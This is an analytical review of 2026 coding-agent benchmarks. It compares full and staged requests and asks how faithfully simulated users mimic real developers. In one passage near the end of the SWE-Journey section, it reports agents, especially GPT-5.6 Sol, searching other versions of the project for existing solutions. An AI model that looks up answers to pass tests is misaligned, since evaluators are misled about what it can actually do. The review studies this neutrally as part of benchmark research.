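Three benchmarks from 2026 compare a full request with a gradual one on the same tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In SWE-Interact, released in June, Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with the full request and 26.7% when a simulated user revealed it bit by bit. In FeatureLoop, from October, the average success rate rose from 40.3% to 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages. In SWE-Journey, also from October, agents did better with a gradual request than a full one when the simulated user was a software architect, but much worse when the user couldn't code. The content of the messages seems to matter more than their number, but all three experiments changed several things at once.

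### SWE-Interact: a vague opening, then corrections

Raghavendra and colleagues chose 25 tasks with complex, layered requirements from each of three single-shot benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas. In the single-shot version, the agent gets the original request, including the function names and inputs that the tests rely on. In the interactive version, only the simulated user has that text.

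The simulated user plays the "expert nitpicker" from SWE-chat. It opens with a short, vague request, approves any reasonable plan and withholds most of its requirements until the agent has written some code. It then asks for one change at a time. Early questions help the agent less than they did in King and Flanigan's study, because this user has instructions to avoid long interviews and leave many decisions to the agent.

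In one session, the user asks the agent to extend a networking library so that one connection can carry several independent streams of data. After the agent builds this, the user says the settings have the wrong fields. In later messages, the user asks for six counters with particular names, a different way to open a stream and a missing method. Each correction is precise, but it comes after the agent has made its own choice.

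After every message from the agent, the user receives a snapshot of the changes and can search the code with commands such as `git` and `grep`. It can't run the program, and it doesn't know what the hidden tests check. (Another benchmark, SWE-WhatIf, tests this simulator itself.)

| Model | Full request | Neutral user | Nitpicker played by Opus 4.7 | Nitpicker played by GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
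| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| Average | 34.9% | 22.9% | 19.5% | 21.4% |

The headline figures, such as 26.7% for Opus 4.8, are averages of the last two columns. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost about half of their single-shot scores, which is too much to explain by chance. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's interactive score runs from 20.2% to 34.3%. Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.5 points, about two tasks, so its result is consistent with no drop.

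### Why the agents failed

The best agents usually found out what the user wanted. To measure this, GPT 5.5 split each full request into small goals, and Sonnet 4.6 judged how many the agent's plan and each version of its code covered. In one task, the user wanted a library catalogue to recognize authors by their ID numbers on other websites. Given a short description, GPT 5.5 wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19.

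By the end of their sessions, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of the goals on average. They still failed about three-quarters or more of the tasks, because code can address every goal and still contain a mistake that makes a test fail.

In the audit of 287 failed runs mentioned earlier, GPT 5.5 could give one run several labels. They break down as follows:

- **About a third** were technical mistakes in code for a requirement that the agent had understood.
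- **About a third** were requirements that the agent had received but never implemented.
- **14%** were misunderstandings or bad assumptions.
- **12%** were requirements that the user never stated.
- **The remaining 7% or so** were regressions.

In one example of a forgotten requirement, the user wanted a messaging library to notify a program when it lost its place as the only reader of a queue. The agent later added a way to promote another program manually, but didn't make it notify the program being replaced.

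When an agent fails a test because the user never stated a requirement, the benchmark is at fault. In one task, the user asked for a function that takes a web address and a list of allowed sites and checks the address against the list. The hidden tests also called the function with the address alone and expected it to use a built-in list, which the agent couldn't have known from the conversation.

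Unstated requirements probably explain part of the drop but not most of it. If 12% of Opus 4.8's failed runs would have passed with every requirement stated, its score would rise by about nine points to roughly 35%, still 15 points below its single-shot score. This estimate is rough because the 12% is a combined figure for all five models, and some of those runs had other faults.

The audit is weaker evidence about the other causes because it doesn't break down the single-shot failures in the same way. Agents also make technical mistakes when they get the full request, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how many of the mistakes in the interactive runs came from the interaction.

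### How much depends on the simulated user?

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a "neutral" user, which didn't have the nitpicker's instructions and gave the requirements when the agent asked for them. In the networking task, it sent a long specification in its first message, approved the plan with one small note and then accepted the code. Sessions with most models had between three and four user messages, compared with about seven for the nitpicker played by Opus 4.7.

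They conclude that a realistic persona makes the task harder, and four of the five models did score lower with the nitpicker. But most of the drop had already occurred with the neutral user. The average score was 34.9% with the full request, 22.9% with the neutral user and 19.5% with the nitpicker, so about 12 of the 15 lost points did not depend on the nitpicker's slow disclosure.

It isn't clear what caused that first loss. The neutral user may have left out details or changed the exact names the tests need. Laban and colleagues found that rewording alone lowered coding scores, even when all the information was in one message. Agents in the interactive version also have extra duties, such as saving a plan and committing each revision. A user that pasted the original request word for word into its first message would separate these effects from gradual disclosure, but the study has no such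 condition.

Changing the model that plays the nitpicker gives a second reason to doubt that gradual disclosure is the main problem. GPT 5.5 followed the persona more closely than Opus 4.7 did. It spread its requirements over more messages, raising the average in sessions with Opus 4.8 from 6.9 to 11.8, and often inspected the code four or five times as much. The slower disclosure should have lowered scores, but the average rose slightly, from 19.5% to 21.4%, and Opus 4.8 gained eight points. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that GPT 5.5 was more likely to have stated every requirement by the end.

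Gradual disclosure does create more rework. The study measures this by adding up the lines changed in every revision, subtracting the lines changed in the final version, and dividing by the latter:

$$\text{churn overhead} = \frac{\sum_{t} c_t - f}{f}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of lines changed in revision $t$, and $f$ is the number of lines that differ between the original project and the finished one. If an agent changes 150 lines over a session and the finished project differs from the original by 100 lines, its overhead is 0.5. Opus 4.8 had the lowest overhead, so a person reviewing its work would have had less discarded code to read.

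### FeatureLoop: complete requests, one stage at a time

Feng and colleagues built each FeatureLoop task around a development goal with two to eight stages. Of the 61 tasks, 33 have only two. In a six-stage task on the drawing program Excalidraw, the agent must first add a menu for creating new shapes from existing ones. It must then connect each new shape to the old one with an arrow, and next make the arrow follow when someone drags either shape. The last three stages add shape conversion, blurring and clipping.

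Each request describes the behaviour needed at that stage, and no later request cancels an earlier one. Of the 147 groups of requirements that arrive after the first stage, 32 share little with the preceding request beyond the project itself. For example, one task combines checks on a web server's modules with a function for displaying durations.

The benchmark runs every task in three ways:

- **Full:** the agent gets all the requirements in one message and works in a single session.
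- **Staged:** the agent gets the first request, finishes its work and then gets the next one. Nobody reports failures.
- **Staged with reports:** after each stage, the agent can also get up to two failure reports and a chance to respond to each.

When a hidden test fails, a fixed model, Hy4-Preview, writes a failure report describing up to two problems as a user would see them, such as an arrow that stays put when its shape moves. The report doesn't mention the test or suggest code. A real user could write the same report, but would first have to find the fault by using the program.

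| Model | Full | Staged | Staged with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Average of 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

All 12 models improved at both steps. Staging alone added 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 18.6). Of the 732 combinations of model and task, 130 succeeded only with staged requests, but 47 succeeded only with the full request.

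### Few repairs, but a large gain

Although only 15.4% of the failed stages recovered, the runs that passed after receiving a report are enough to account for the whole 12.4-point gain in the success rate. With reports available, 369 of the 732 runs (50.4%) passed without receiving any, which is about the same as the score for staged requests alone. Another 100 runs (13.7%) passed after receiving at least one.

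A few very hard tasks also strongly affect the 15.4% figure. An agent that never fixes a fault fails again at every later stage, so one run can add several failed stages to the count. The nine TypeScript tasks supplied 354 of the 733 failed stages, and only 14 of those recovered. In the other tasks, which make up most of the benchmark, 99 of 379 recovered (26%), so repairs were still unreliable but less rare there than in the benchmark overall.

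Feng and colleagues examined the 263 runs that still failed with reports and found a gap in the agent's own testing in 75.3% of them. The agent either hadn't checked what the user would do or had checked a substitute. In some runs, for example, a helper function passed the agent's test while the live program kept using the old code.

Even a strong model can fail to fix a mistake after a clear report. In a task on Socket.IO, a library for live communication between browsers and servers, GPT-6 Astra confused a worker process with its ID number. It still hadn't found the mistake after two reports, although eight of the other 11 models completed the task.

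### SWE-Journey: the same work for four kinds of user

SWE-Journey, by Deng and colleagues (not the group behind SWE-bench Pro), uses much longer tasks. Its 30 tasks average 19.8 subtasks each, and the reference patches for one task change about 768 lines in total. Claude Opus 4.8 planned the tasks from existing ones in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. GLM-5.2 then wrote the requests, the reference patches and the tests.

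The main score is the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass at the end. An agent gets credit for unfinished work, so the scores aren't comparable with the all-or-nothing results of the other two benchmarks.

GLM-5.2 also plays the user, with four personas that draw on SWE-chat. The scores below are averages over 13 models.

| Persona | How the user behaves | User turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
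| Non-coder | describes symptoms, may start with a wrong idea and change it later, checks nothing | 13.6 | 23.0% |
| Product manager | gives brief, stable goals, checks nothing | 7.8 | 30.5% |
| New developer | directs the agent step by step, may change direction, makes single checks | 25.8 | 35.6% |
| Software architect | agrees on an approach first, adds details, tests systematically and gives evidence | 25.9 | 78.5% |

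For comparison, 11 of the models also received every requirement in a single long message. They passed an average of 60.3% of the tests. The same 11 models averaged 75.9% with the architect, 34.1% with the new developer, 28.4% with the product manager and 21.8% with the non-coder. Each of the 11 scored higher with the architect than with the single message, and lower with the other three. The gain with the architect ranged from 0.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 26.1 for the smaller Qwen3.5 model.

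Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol weren't in that comparison, but their scores depended even more on the user. Opus 5 passed 93.6% of the tests with the architect and 28.4% with the non-coder. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91.6% and 30.6%. Both models could do the work with enough help from the user.

A session about Matplotlib, a charting library, shows how a non-coder can mislead an agent. The user says that the dates on a chart look cramped and asks for larger text. Opus 5 finds that the spaces between the words have disappeared, explains why larger text won't help and gets permission to fix the real fault. The user then reports that foreign month names come out garbled, and asks the agent to replace them with English ones and delete any unusual symbols. But the task requires support for foreign names and symbols, so an agent that obeyed would remove features that the tests check.

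### What the personas change

The simulator can run a subtask's hidden tests before it replies, and the persona determines whether it relies on the results. The architect writes clearer messages and also tests systematically, while the non-coder relies on its impression or the agent's own report. A separate check is meant to stop the simulated user from revealing hidden information, but the user can still reveal what a hidden test found by correctly describing which behaviour is still broken.

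The simulator also tracks the user's confidence, which starts at 50 and changes by up to 10 points per turn. If it reaches zero, the user gives up. The architect's confidence averaged 42 and the non-coder's 59, although the architect ended up with far better software. A user who can't check the work may be satisfied with code that fails most of its tests.

An LLM judge examined the agents' errors. With the non-coder, agents picked the wrong part of the code in 72.2% of the turns in which they settled on a place to edit. This fell to 55.6% with the product manager, 40.7% with the new developer and 22.5% with the architect. These rates include cases where an agent followed a bad suggestion from the user, so part of the difference comes directly from the users' wrong directions.

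Agents also asked the architect for input in 40.3% of turns but asked the non-coder in only 29.9%, even though the non-coder's requests were less clear. But asking more often doesn't always lead to better results. Opus 5 asked for input in 55.2% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.6%, yet they passed almost the same share of tests across the four personas (52.2% and 51.5%).

The 23.0% for the non-coder persona is probably too pessimistic for real non-coders. Deng and colleagues found only 27 sessions by non-coders in the SWE-chat data they used. In those sessions, stable goals were about 3.5 times as common as in the whole collection, and changes of direction were slightly less common. The researchers still gave the persona changing goals, to distinguish it from the product manager and to test agents with a less cooperative user. They acknowledge that the personas don't reproduce how often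 real users behave in these ways.

Some agents also tried to find the solutions in other versions of the project. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in an average of 7.3 turns per session. When the user accepted each stage, its code had passed 76.8% of the tests for the original tasks, whose solutions are online, but 47.5% of the tests for the newly written tasks. These searches don't seem to explain the architect's advantage, because agents found code from other versions in a smaller share of turns with the architect (3.6%) than with the non-coder (8.7%).

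### What could explain the disagreement?

| | SWE-Interact | FeatureLoop | SWE-Journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clear the messages are | vague opening, then precise corrections | each stage has a complete request | depends on the persona |
| Information from hidden tests | none | in the failure reports | available to the user, who may or may not rely on it |
| Extra attempts | one after each user message | one per stage, plus up to two corrections | one after each user message |
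| Extra tokens, compared with the full request | 1.6 to 4.5 times as many | 1.7 times as many, or 2.6 times with reports | no comparison |
| Requirements the user never states | 12% of failure labels | none, by design | not measured |
| Change from the full request | 2.5 to 24 points lower | 11.3 points higher, or 23.8 with reports | 15.6 points higher with the architect, 26 to 38 lower with the others |

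Differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement, because FeatureLoop and SWE-Journey tested several of the same ones. Kimi K3, for example, gained almost 15 points from staged requests in FeatureLoop. In SWE-Journey, it passed 68.0% of the tests with the full request, 81.0% with the architect and 22.6% with the non-coder.

The data show that receiving a task in pieces isn't harmful in itself. FeatureLoop's agents improved even without failure reports when each piece was a complete request. Similarly, Laban and colleagues found that models translated a document as well a few sentences at a time as all at once. A developer with a list of new features may therefore benefit from requesting them one at a time, provided that each request includes everything the agent needs to know.

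A lack of **clarity** is a likely reason for the losses in the other two benchmarks, but neither tests it separately. SWE-Journey comes closest. Its new developer and architect personas sent almost the same number of messages, yet the agents passed 35.6% of the tests with the new developer and 78.5% with the architect, so the number of messages can't explain the gap. But the personas also differ in expertise, stability and testing, and Deng and colleagues warn that their results don't separate these effects.

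**Feedback based on hidden tests** is the best-supported cause of improvement. In FeatureLoop, it is the only planned difference between the second and third versions, and the number of runs that passed after a report, 100, matches the size of the gain. It can't explain the earlier gain from staging, because the agents received no reports then. It may well explain much of the architect's advantage over a single full request, but nobody has checked this by running SWE-Journey with an architect who can't use the tests.

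The effect of **extra attempts and tokens** is still uncertain. Agents in SWE-Interact used more tokens and did worse, so extra work alone doesn't guarantee better results. In FeatureLoop, GPT-6 Astra used 5.3 times as many tokens with staged requests as with the full one, while Grok 4.6 used only 1.2 times as many, yet both gained 9.8 points. Token counts are an imperfect measure of effort, though, because they also rise when an agent rereads a longer conversation. Still, each new request gives the agent a chance to notice and repair an old mistake that it wouldn't get with the full request. In SWE-Journey, an agent with the full request could take 2,000 steps in total, while the interactive version allowed 250 after every user message, or about 6,500 in a typical session with the architect.

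SWE-Interact's audit shows that unstated requirements lowered its scores. They could matter even more in SWE-Journey, where the product manager averaged only 7.8 turns for almost 20 subtasks and accepted work without checking it. The published results don't include how many requirements each persona stated, so a low score could mean that the agent failed to carry out a request or that the user never made it.

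Agents in these benchmarks may stick with their early mistakes, as Laban and colleagues suspect chat models do, but this is also a conjecture. Agents in SWE-Interact do forget requirements, which is consistent with it, but long sessions or difficult tasks could also be the cause.

A fairer test would give every agent the same original text and the same number of turns. One group would get the whole text in the first turn, then only requests to check its work and continue. The other would get the text split into pieces across the turns but otherwise unchanged. Any difference in their scores would then come from when the information arrived.

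## Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

A simulated user can copy a recorded person's messages fairly well and still react wrongly when a new agent does something the recorded agent never did. SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf, both from 2026, turn real coding sessions into tests for other agents. UserSWE, from October 2026, bases its simulated users on logs from a commercial coding assistant. All three are closer to real use than a single fixed persona like the nitpicker in SWE-Interact. But none of them tested the new agents with people doing the same tasks live, so it's still largely unknown how well the scores predict what people would experience.

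### Why the old replies stop fitting

A developer's recorded messages may not fit a new agent's work, because they respond to what the first agent did. Suppose a developer asked an agent for an online shop's invoice function, and replied "No decimals for yen" when the agent gave yen amounts two decimals. If a harness sends the same two messages to a new agent that rounds yen correctly the first time, the second message refers to a fault that isn't there, and the agent may break working code while looking for it. If the new agent deletes the refund code, the recording contains no objection, because the first agent never did that.

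*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that a recording doesn't always determine the right reply once the agent's answers and files differ from the original ones. The simulated user has to keep the real user's aims and apply them to different work.

*VibeSWEBench* splits recorded failures into separate single-turn tasks and keeps the corrections that people wrote, so it doesn't simulate a user. These tasks can show whether an agent uses a real correction well, but not whether the agent would have needed one.

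### SWE-Together: deciding when to speak

Wu and colleagues, at Meta, began with 11,260 sessions from four public collections and selected their 109 tasks in three stages:

1. Fixed rules kept sessions with several user messages, real code changes and an established public repository.
2. A language model rejected sessions whose main work a new agent couldn't repeat locally, such as managing pull requests or using a private account.
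3. An agent restored each repository to its starting state, found out how to build and test it, and wrote the tests and the instructions for the simulated user.

SWE-chat supplied 48 of the tasks. The rules also removed sessions in which the user wrote most of the final change. That makes sense for a test of agents, but it excludes users who lost patience and made the change themselves.

After each agent turn, the simulated user receives a summary of the agent's work. It also has a description of the original user's aims, that user's later messages, and the conditions for sending each one. It can then ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or tell the agent to look at something external. By default it stays silent, so the agent continues and the unsent message remains available for later. The simulated user can't interrupt a turn, edit files or see the screen.

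An LLM judge grades the final code against a list of weighted goals. A model writes the list once per task, before any agent is tested, so every agent is graded on the same goals. The judge marks each goal as met or not, and a run passes if it meets goals worth at least 85% of the total weight. Wu and colleagues also run tests, but not as the main score, partly because fixed tests can miss requirements that came up during the conversation.

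For the User Correction score mentioned earlier, they label every message from the simulated user and calculate

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}$$

In a correction, the user says that something is wrong, while in a nudge the user only hints at it. Two corrections and one nudge add up to 2.2. New requests and approvals don't count.

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed in both runs | User Correction |
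|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Across the seven models, the correlation between the share of runs passed and User Correction is −0.92. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less steering. The overall pattern is clear, but it depends heavily on the models at the two ends of the table. Without MiniMax-2.7, the correlation is −0.81, and the two GLM models needed slightly fewer corrections than GPT-5.5 although they passed fewer runs. The pass rate and User Correction also overlap, since an agent that does poor work gives the user more to correct. Wu and colleagues originally hypothesized that a stronger model needs less help to reach the same result,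 and testing that would require comparing runs that ended equally well.

### Why the reference patches fail so often

The original sessions' own code changes pass only about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues could extract a reference patch for 93 of the 109 tasks, and 73 of those passed. They give three reasons for the failures:

- Roughly 35% of the unmet goals concern the way of working, such as finding the cause before editing or explaining the change to the user. A patch can't show either.
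- Some patches are incomplete because the original work was spread over several commits or sessions.
- A few of the original solutions were faulty. One fixed several parts of the code but left the main bug.

The 78% therefore isn't an upper limit for agents or a pass rate for human developers. The 15-point gap between it and Opus 4.8's 63% isn't a strict comparison either, because the 63% covers all 109 tasks.

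### Can people spot the simulation?

Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. The pairs came from 52 tasks and three models. People picked the simulation in 46% of 312 judgments. Guessing would give 50%, which lies inside the 95% confidence interval of 40.5% to 51.6%, so the result is not reliable evidence that people could tell the difference.

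A second check measured whether the simulated user asked for the same things as the original user. The combined score was between 0.70 and 0.72 for six of the seven models and 0.68 for GPT-5.5. The simulated user was therefore similar for every model, which makes comparisons between models fairer. But the simulated users expressed only about 71% to 74% of what the original users had asked for, by the study's weighted measure. Some of the omissions may be correct, because a user doesn't need to ask for something the agent has already done.

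### SWE-WhatIf: recording the reasons

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, describe a simulated user that works from the recorded person's reasons and not from a list of their messages. Language models read the recording and extract three things:

- **intents**, the outcomes or information the user wanted
- **criteria**, what had to be true for the user to accept each outcome
- **conditions**, what led the user to raise an intent or drop it

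In one recorded session, a user wanted a command-line tool to print its help text when someone typed an argument without the flag it needs. The user also wanted the change made on a new branch and then reviewed. The reviewer suggested a short hint explaining why the help text appears, and the user asked for it if it was a small change. In the model of this user, the hint is an intent that applies only after a review suggests it.

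A new agent then attempted the same task. Its first version printed the help text even when the flag was there, so the simulated user asked for a narrower check. The agent fixed that but couldn't run the project's review command, which had worked in the recording, so the simulated user told it to review the code itself. That review didn't suggest a hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay with the same agent, the review did suggest a message, and the simulated user requested it.

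After every agent turn, a language model checks which criteria and conditions the agent's work has met. Ordinary code updates the status of each intent, and a language model then chooses the next request and writes it in the recorded person's style. If the agent makes no progress on an intent for four turns, the simulated user drops it. Building the model of one user costs about $3, and each simulated reply costs less than a cent.

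### Three tests on 89 sessions

Kim, Wu and Kim compared their design with three others on 65 of the SWE-Together sessions and 24 newer ones from SWE-chat. All four used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. One was a plain simulator that received only the user's intents and criteria.

The **replication** test stops a recording before one of the user's replies and has the simulator write that reply. An LLM judge rates how closely the result matches the real reply in content and style. In a harder version, the simulator writes three replies in a row. The **robustness** test repeats this after a language model has paraphrased the session and merged some of the user's messages.

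For the **adaptation** test, a language model lists the actions that the recorded user had objected to, such as committing code too early. One agent gets instructions to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts properly, the second agent should finish more of the work or need fewer messages. The score for each replay is

$$\text{burden-adjusted success} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1}$$

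where $s$ is the percentage of goals met, and $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. The win rate is how often the avoiding agent scores higher, with a tie as half a win. A simulator that can't tell the agents apart would give about 50.

| Simulated user | Replication | Robustness | Adaptation (win rate) |
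|---|---|---|---|
| Intents and criteria only | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1 |
| SWE-Interact's | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6 |
| SWE-Together's | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6 |
| SWE-WhatIf's | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3 |
| SWE-WhatIf's, without the style instructions | 46.9 | 43.7 | 62.9 |

SWE-Together's simulator copies recorded users almost as well as SWE-WhatIf's. Neither is close to perfect, since a score of 50 means an average rating of 3 out of 5. Both simulators' instructions also come from the whole recording, including the replies they were supposed to write, so good replication doesn't show that a simulator could predict what a person would say next.

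Only the two versions of SWE-WhatIf favoured the avoiding agent significantly more often than chance. With the full version, that agent won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied the rest. SWE-Together's 55.6 is compatible with no preference (p = 0.31). The study tests each simulator only against chance, not against the others, so the size of SWE-WhatIf's lead is less certain. There is also no score for a real user, so it is hard to say whether 66.3 is a good score or just higher than the other simulators' scores.

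SWE-Together probably got this result because its simulator has no suitable message when an agent leaves the recorded path. An analysis of 178 replays per simulator found that in 96.1% of SWE-Together's replays, the simulated user at least once let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in, or kept the session going after the real user had stopped. This happened in 5.6% of SWE-WhatIf's replays. A language model did the labelling, with substantial but imperfect agreement with a researcher. In 52.2% of SWE-WhatIf's replays, however, the simulated user asked for work the real user never wanted, such as another round of checks.

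The scoring may also favour SWE-WhatIf slightly. Burden-adjusted success counts every message as a burden, while SWE-Together's own measure ignores messages that don't correct anything. The score can also rise because the simulated user gave up early. If the real user sent seven messages and the simulated one gives up after three, the multiplier is 8/4, so an agent that met half the goals scores 100. In a later comparison of coding models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 55.1% of the goals on one group of tasks and scored 89.2.

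### Looking human and reacting correctly

A simulated user who types "ok, continue" in lower case after every turn looks human, but that reply is wrong if the agent has just put the decimals back on yen amounts, and the test will miss the regression. A stiff, overly polite message that points out the decimals would be much more useful. The messages alone are enough to judge style, but not whether the user reacted correctly, which depends on what the agent did and what this particular user cared about.

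SWE-WhatIf's results show that one of the two properties can change without the other. Removing the style instructions from its simulated user lowered the style score for single replies from 57.0 to 54.2 but left the content score at 49.5. The simulated user still favoured the avoiding agent significantly more often than chance.

Kim, Wu and Kim also had a language model guess which user was real. It was right in about 98% of whole sessions with SWE-Together's simulator and about 75% with SWE-WhatIf's. The 46% that Wu and colleagues reported came from human judges, in an experiment with different agents and a different model playing the user. A language model may detect a repeated pattern, such as too many passive replies, that people overlook when they compare two long sessions. The finding that people can't tell the difference may therefore not hold for other judges or sessions.

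*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct example from customer service. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. The researchers then rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it behave more like the people. On a trial set of 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the average gap between its success rates and those of real users grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

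For this reason, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) scores natural behaviour separately from outcomes. It measures outcomes by checking whether simulated conversations succeed and fail on the same tasks as the matching human ones. Comparing what simulated and real users say can still miss errors in when they speak. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), 59.65% of simulated follow-ups contained every requirement in the developer's real message, and another 29.82% shared at least one. But these percentages cover only the 171 of 210 cases in which both the developer and the simulator had something substantive to say, so they exclude cases in which only one of them did.

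### UserSWE: users who are vague or mistaken

In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant and measured how users describe bugs and how their style changes from one message to the next. They did not reconstruct individual people.

Each message fits one of eight personas, which combine a clear or vague symptom with one of four positions on its cause. The user suggests no cause, the correct one, a mistaken one that they drop after a reasoned objection, or a mistaken one that they defend until they see evidence. Among the 13,530 sessions that changed code, 53.0% opened with a clear symptom and no suggested cause, 22.9% with a vague symptom and no cause, and 19.0% with a clear symptom and the correct cause. Only 0.72% kept a clear symptom and the correct cause for five turns in a row on the same issue.

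For each of the 72 tasks, the harness draws a sequence of personas before any agent starts, so every agent faces the same changes in the user's style. The simulated user can reveal only facts from a fixed pool. Tests run after every turn, and the run ends when they all pass or the turns run out. Single-issue tasks allow five turns, and the 22 tasks with two linked issues allow eight. In the two-issue tasks, the user mentions the second issue only after the agent has fixed the first.

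The main score rewards early success:

$$\text{LDPR} = \frac{K + 1 - k}{K}$$

$K$ is the number of turns allowed and $k$ is the number used. An unsolved task scores zero. A turn in which the agent doesn't edit any code, for example because it asks a question, counts as half a turn. Solving a task in two full turns when five are allowed scores 0.8.

| Model | Solved in 1 turn | Within 3 turns | Within 8 turns | LDPR |
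|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 58.3% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% | 0.561 |

Wu, Luo and colleagues emphasise that the ranking depends on the number of turns. Fable 5.1 leads after one turn and GPT-6 Astra after eight. But Astra's final lead over Opus 5 is a single task, and only 5 of the 55 pairs among the 11 agents differ reliably in how many tasks they solve in the end, while 17 pairs differ reliably in LDPR. The one-turn scores also understate what the agents can do alone, because the 22 two-issue tasks are impossible to finish in one turn.

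Four agents also worked on the 50 single-issue tasks with an ideal user, who was always clear and correct. Compared with those runs, LDPR with the changing personas was lower by 0.020 for Opus 5, 0.066 for DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash and 0.076 for GPT-6 Astra, but higher by 0.042 for Kimi K3. An ideal user probably makes the test somewhat easier for most agents, although four agents are too few to be sure.

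The logs make UserSWE realistic about how often users are vague or wrong, but less so about how a user reacts to a particular agent. The researchers designed the eight personas and the rules for choosing the next fact themselves, and the simulated user can rely on test results that a real user wouldn't have. A bad answer can't make the simulated user vaguer or more careful, because the sequence of personas is set in advance. Reviewers spent 50 hours checking that the messages were plausible, but they weren't the people who had reported the bugs.

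### Do users recognise themselves?

Kim, Wu and Kim consulted the people they were simulating, sixteen users of coding agents who each supplied one of their own sessions. Six had non-technical jobs. Each participant first predicted how three agents would rank, then read replays in which a simulated version of themselves worked with each agent for up to three turns.

Thirteen of the 16 participants agreed that the simulation worded its messages as they would, and 13 agreed that it made requests and reacted as they would. Participants marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three participants found that the simulation kept insisting on something they would have let go. In one case, it kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access.

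After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 participants changed their ranking of the agents, and 10 changed their first choice. Three agents can be ranked in only six ways, so if everyone had ranked them at random the second time, about 13 would have changed their ranking and about 11 their first choice. The changes are therefore not strong evidence that the replays were informative. The written answers are more informative. Twelve participants said that a smaller, cheaper model had been good enough for their session. This doesn't establish that it would have been good enough if they had worked with it themselves, especially as the replays were short and used only partly rebuilt projects.

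### What only live users could show

A person working with an agent can also edit files by hand, run the program or look something up, which a simulator that only writes messages can't do. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) recorded the activity of 1,246 professional developers in their code editors over three days and compared it with activity generated by a language model. The simulated activity differed substantially from the real activity in variety, timing and exploration.

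A live user may also think of a better feature after seeing an agent's design and ask for it, while SWE-WhatIf's simulated user is limited to what the recorded person wanted. The simulated user also ignores anything that person never reacted to. For example, if a new agent fills the code with comments, the simulated user won't mention them unless comments came up in the recording. And because SWE-WhatIf treats silence as acceptance, it misses any dissatisfaction the recorded person didn't express.

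A simulator also can't establish whether people got what they needed. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Agents also solved more tasks with most general-purpose simulators than with people, up to 77.8% compared with 63.6%. The simulators tended to be more polite, give more details at once and complain less.

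Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated customers made agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a few points from every score can't correct the error. Changing only the model that played the customer shifted success rates by up to nine points. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to coding, which still lacks a comparable experiment with live users.

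Rankings from real use provide a partial check on simulated users. Kim, Wu and Kim compared three benchmarks' rankings of five coding models with the ranking on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions. SWE-WhatIf's ranking agreed most closely (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), followed by those of SWE-Together (0.60) and DeepSWE, which has no user (0.53). Five models form only ten pairs, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is a single pair. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) recommends collecting more data of this kind from tools people already use, though, as in SWE-chat, different agents would rarely face the same task.

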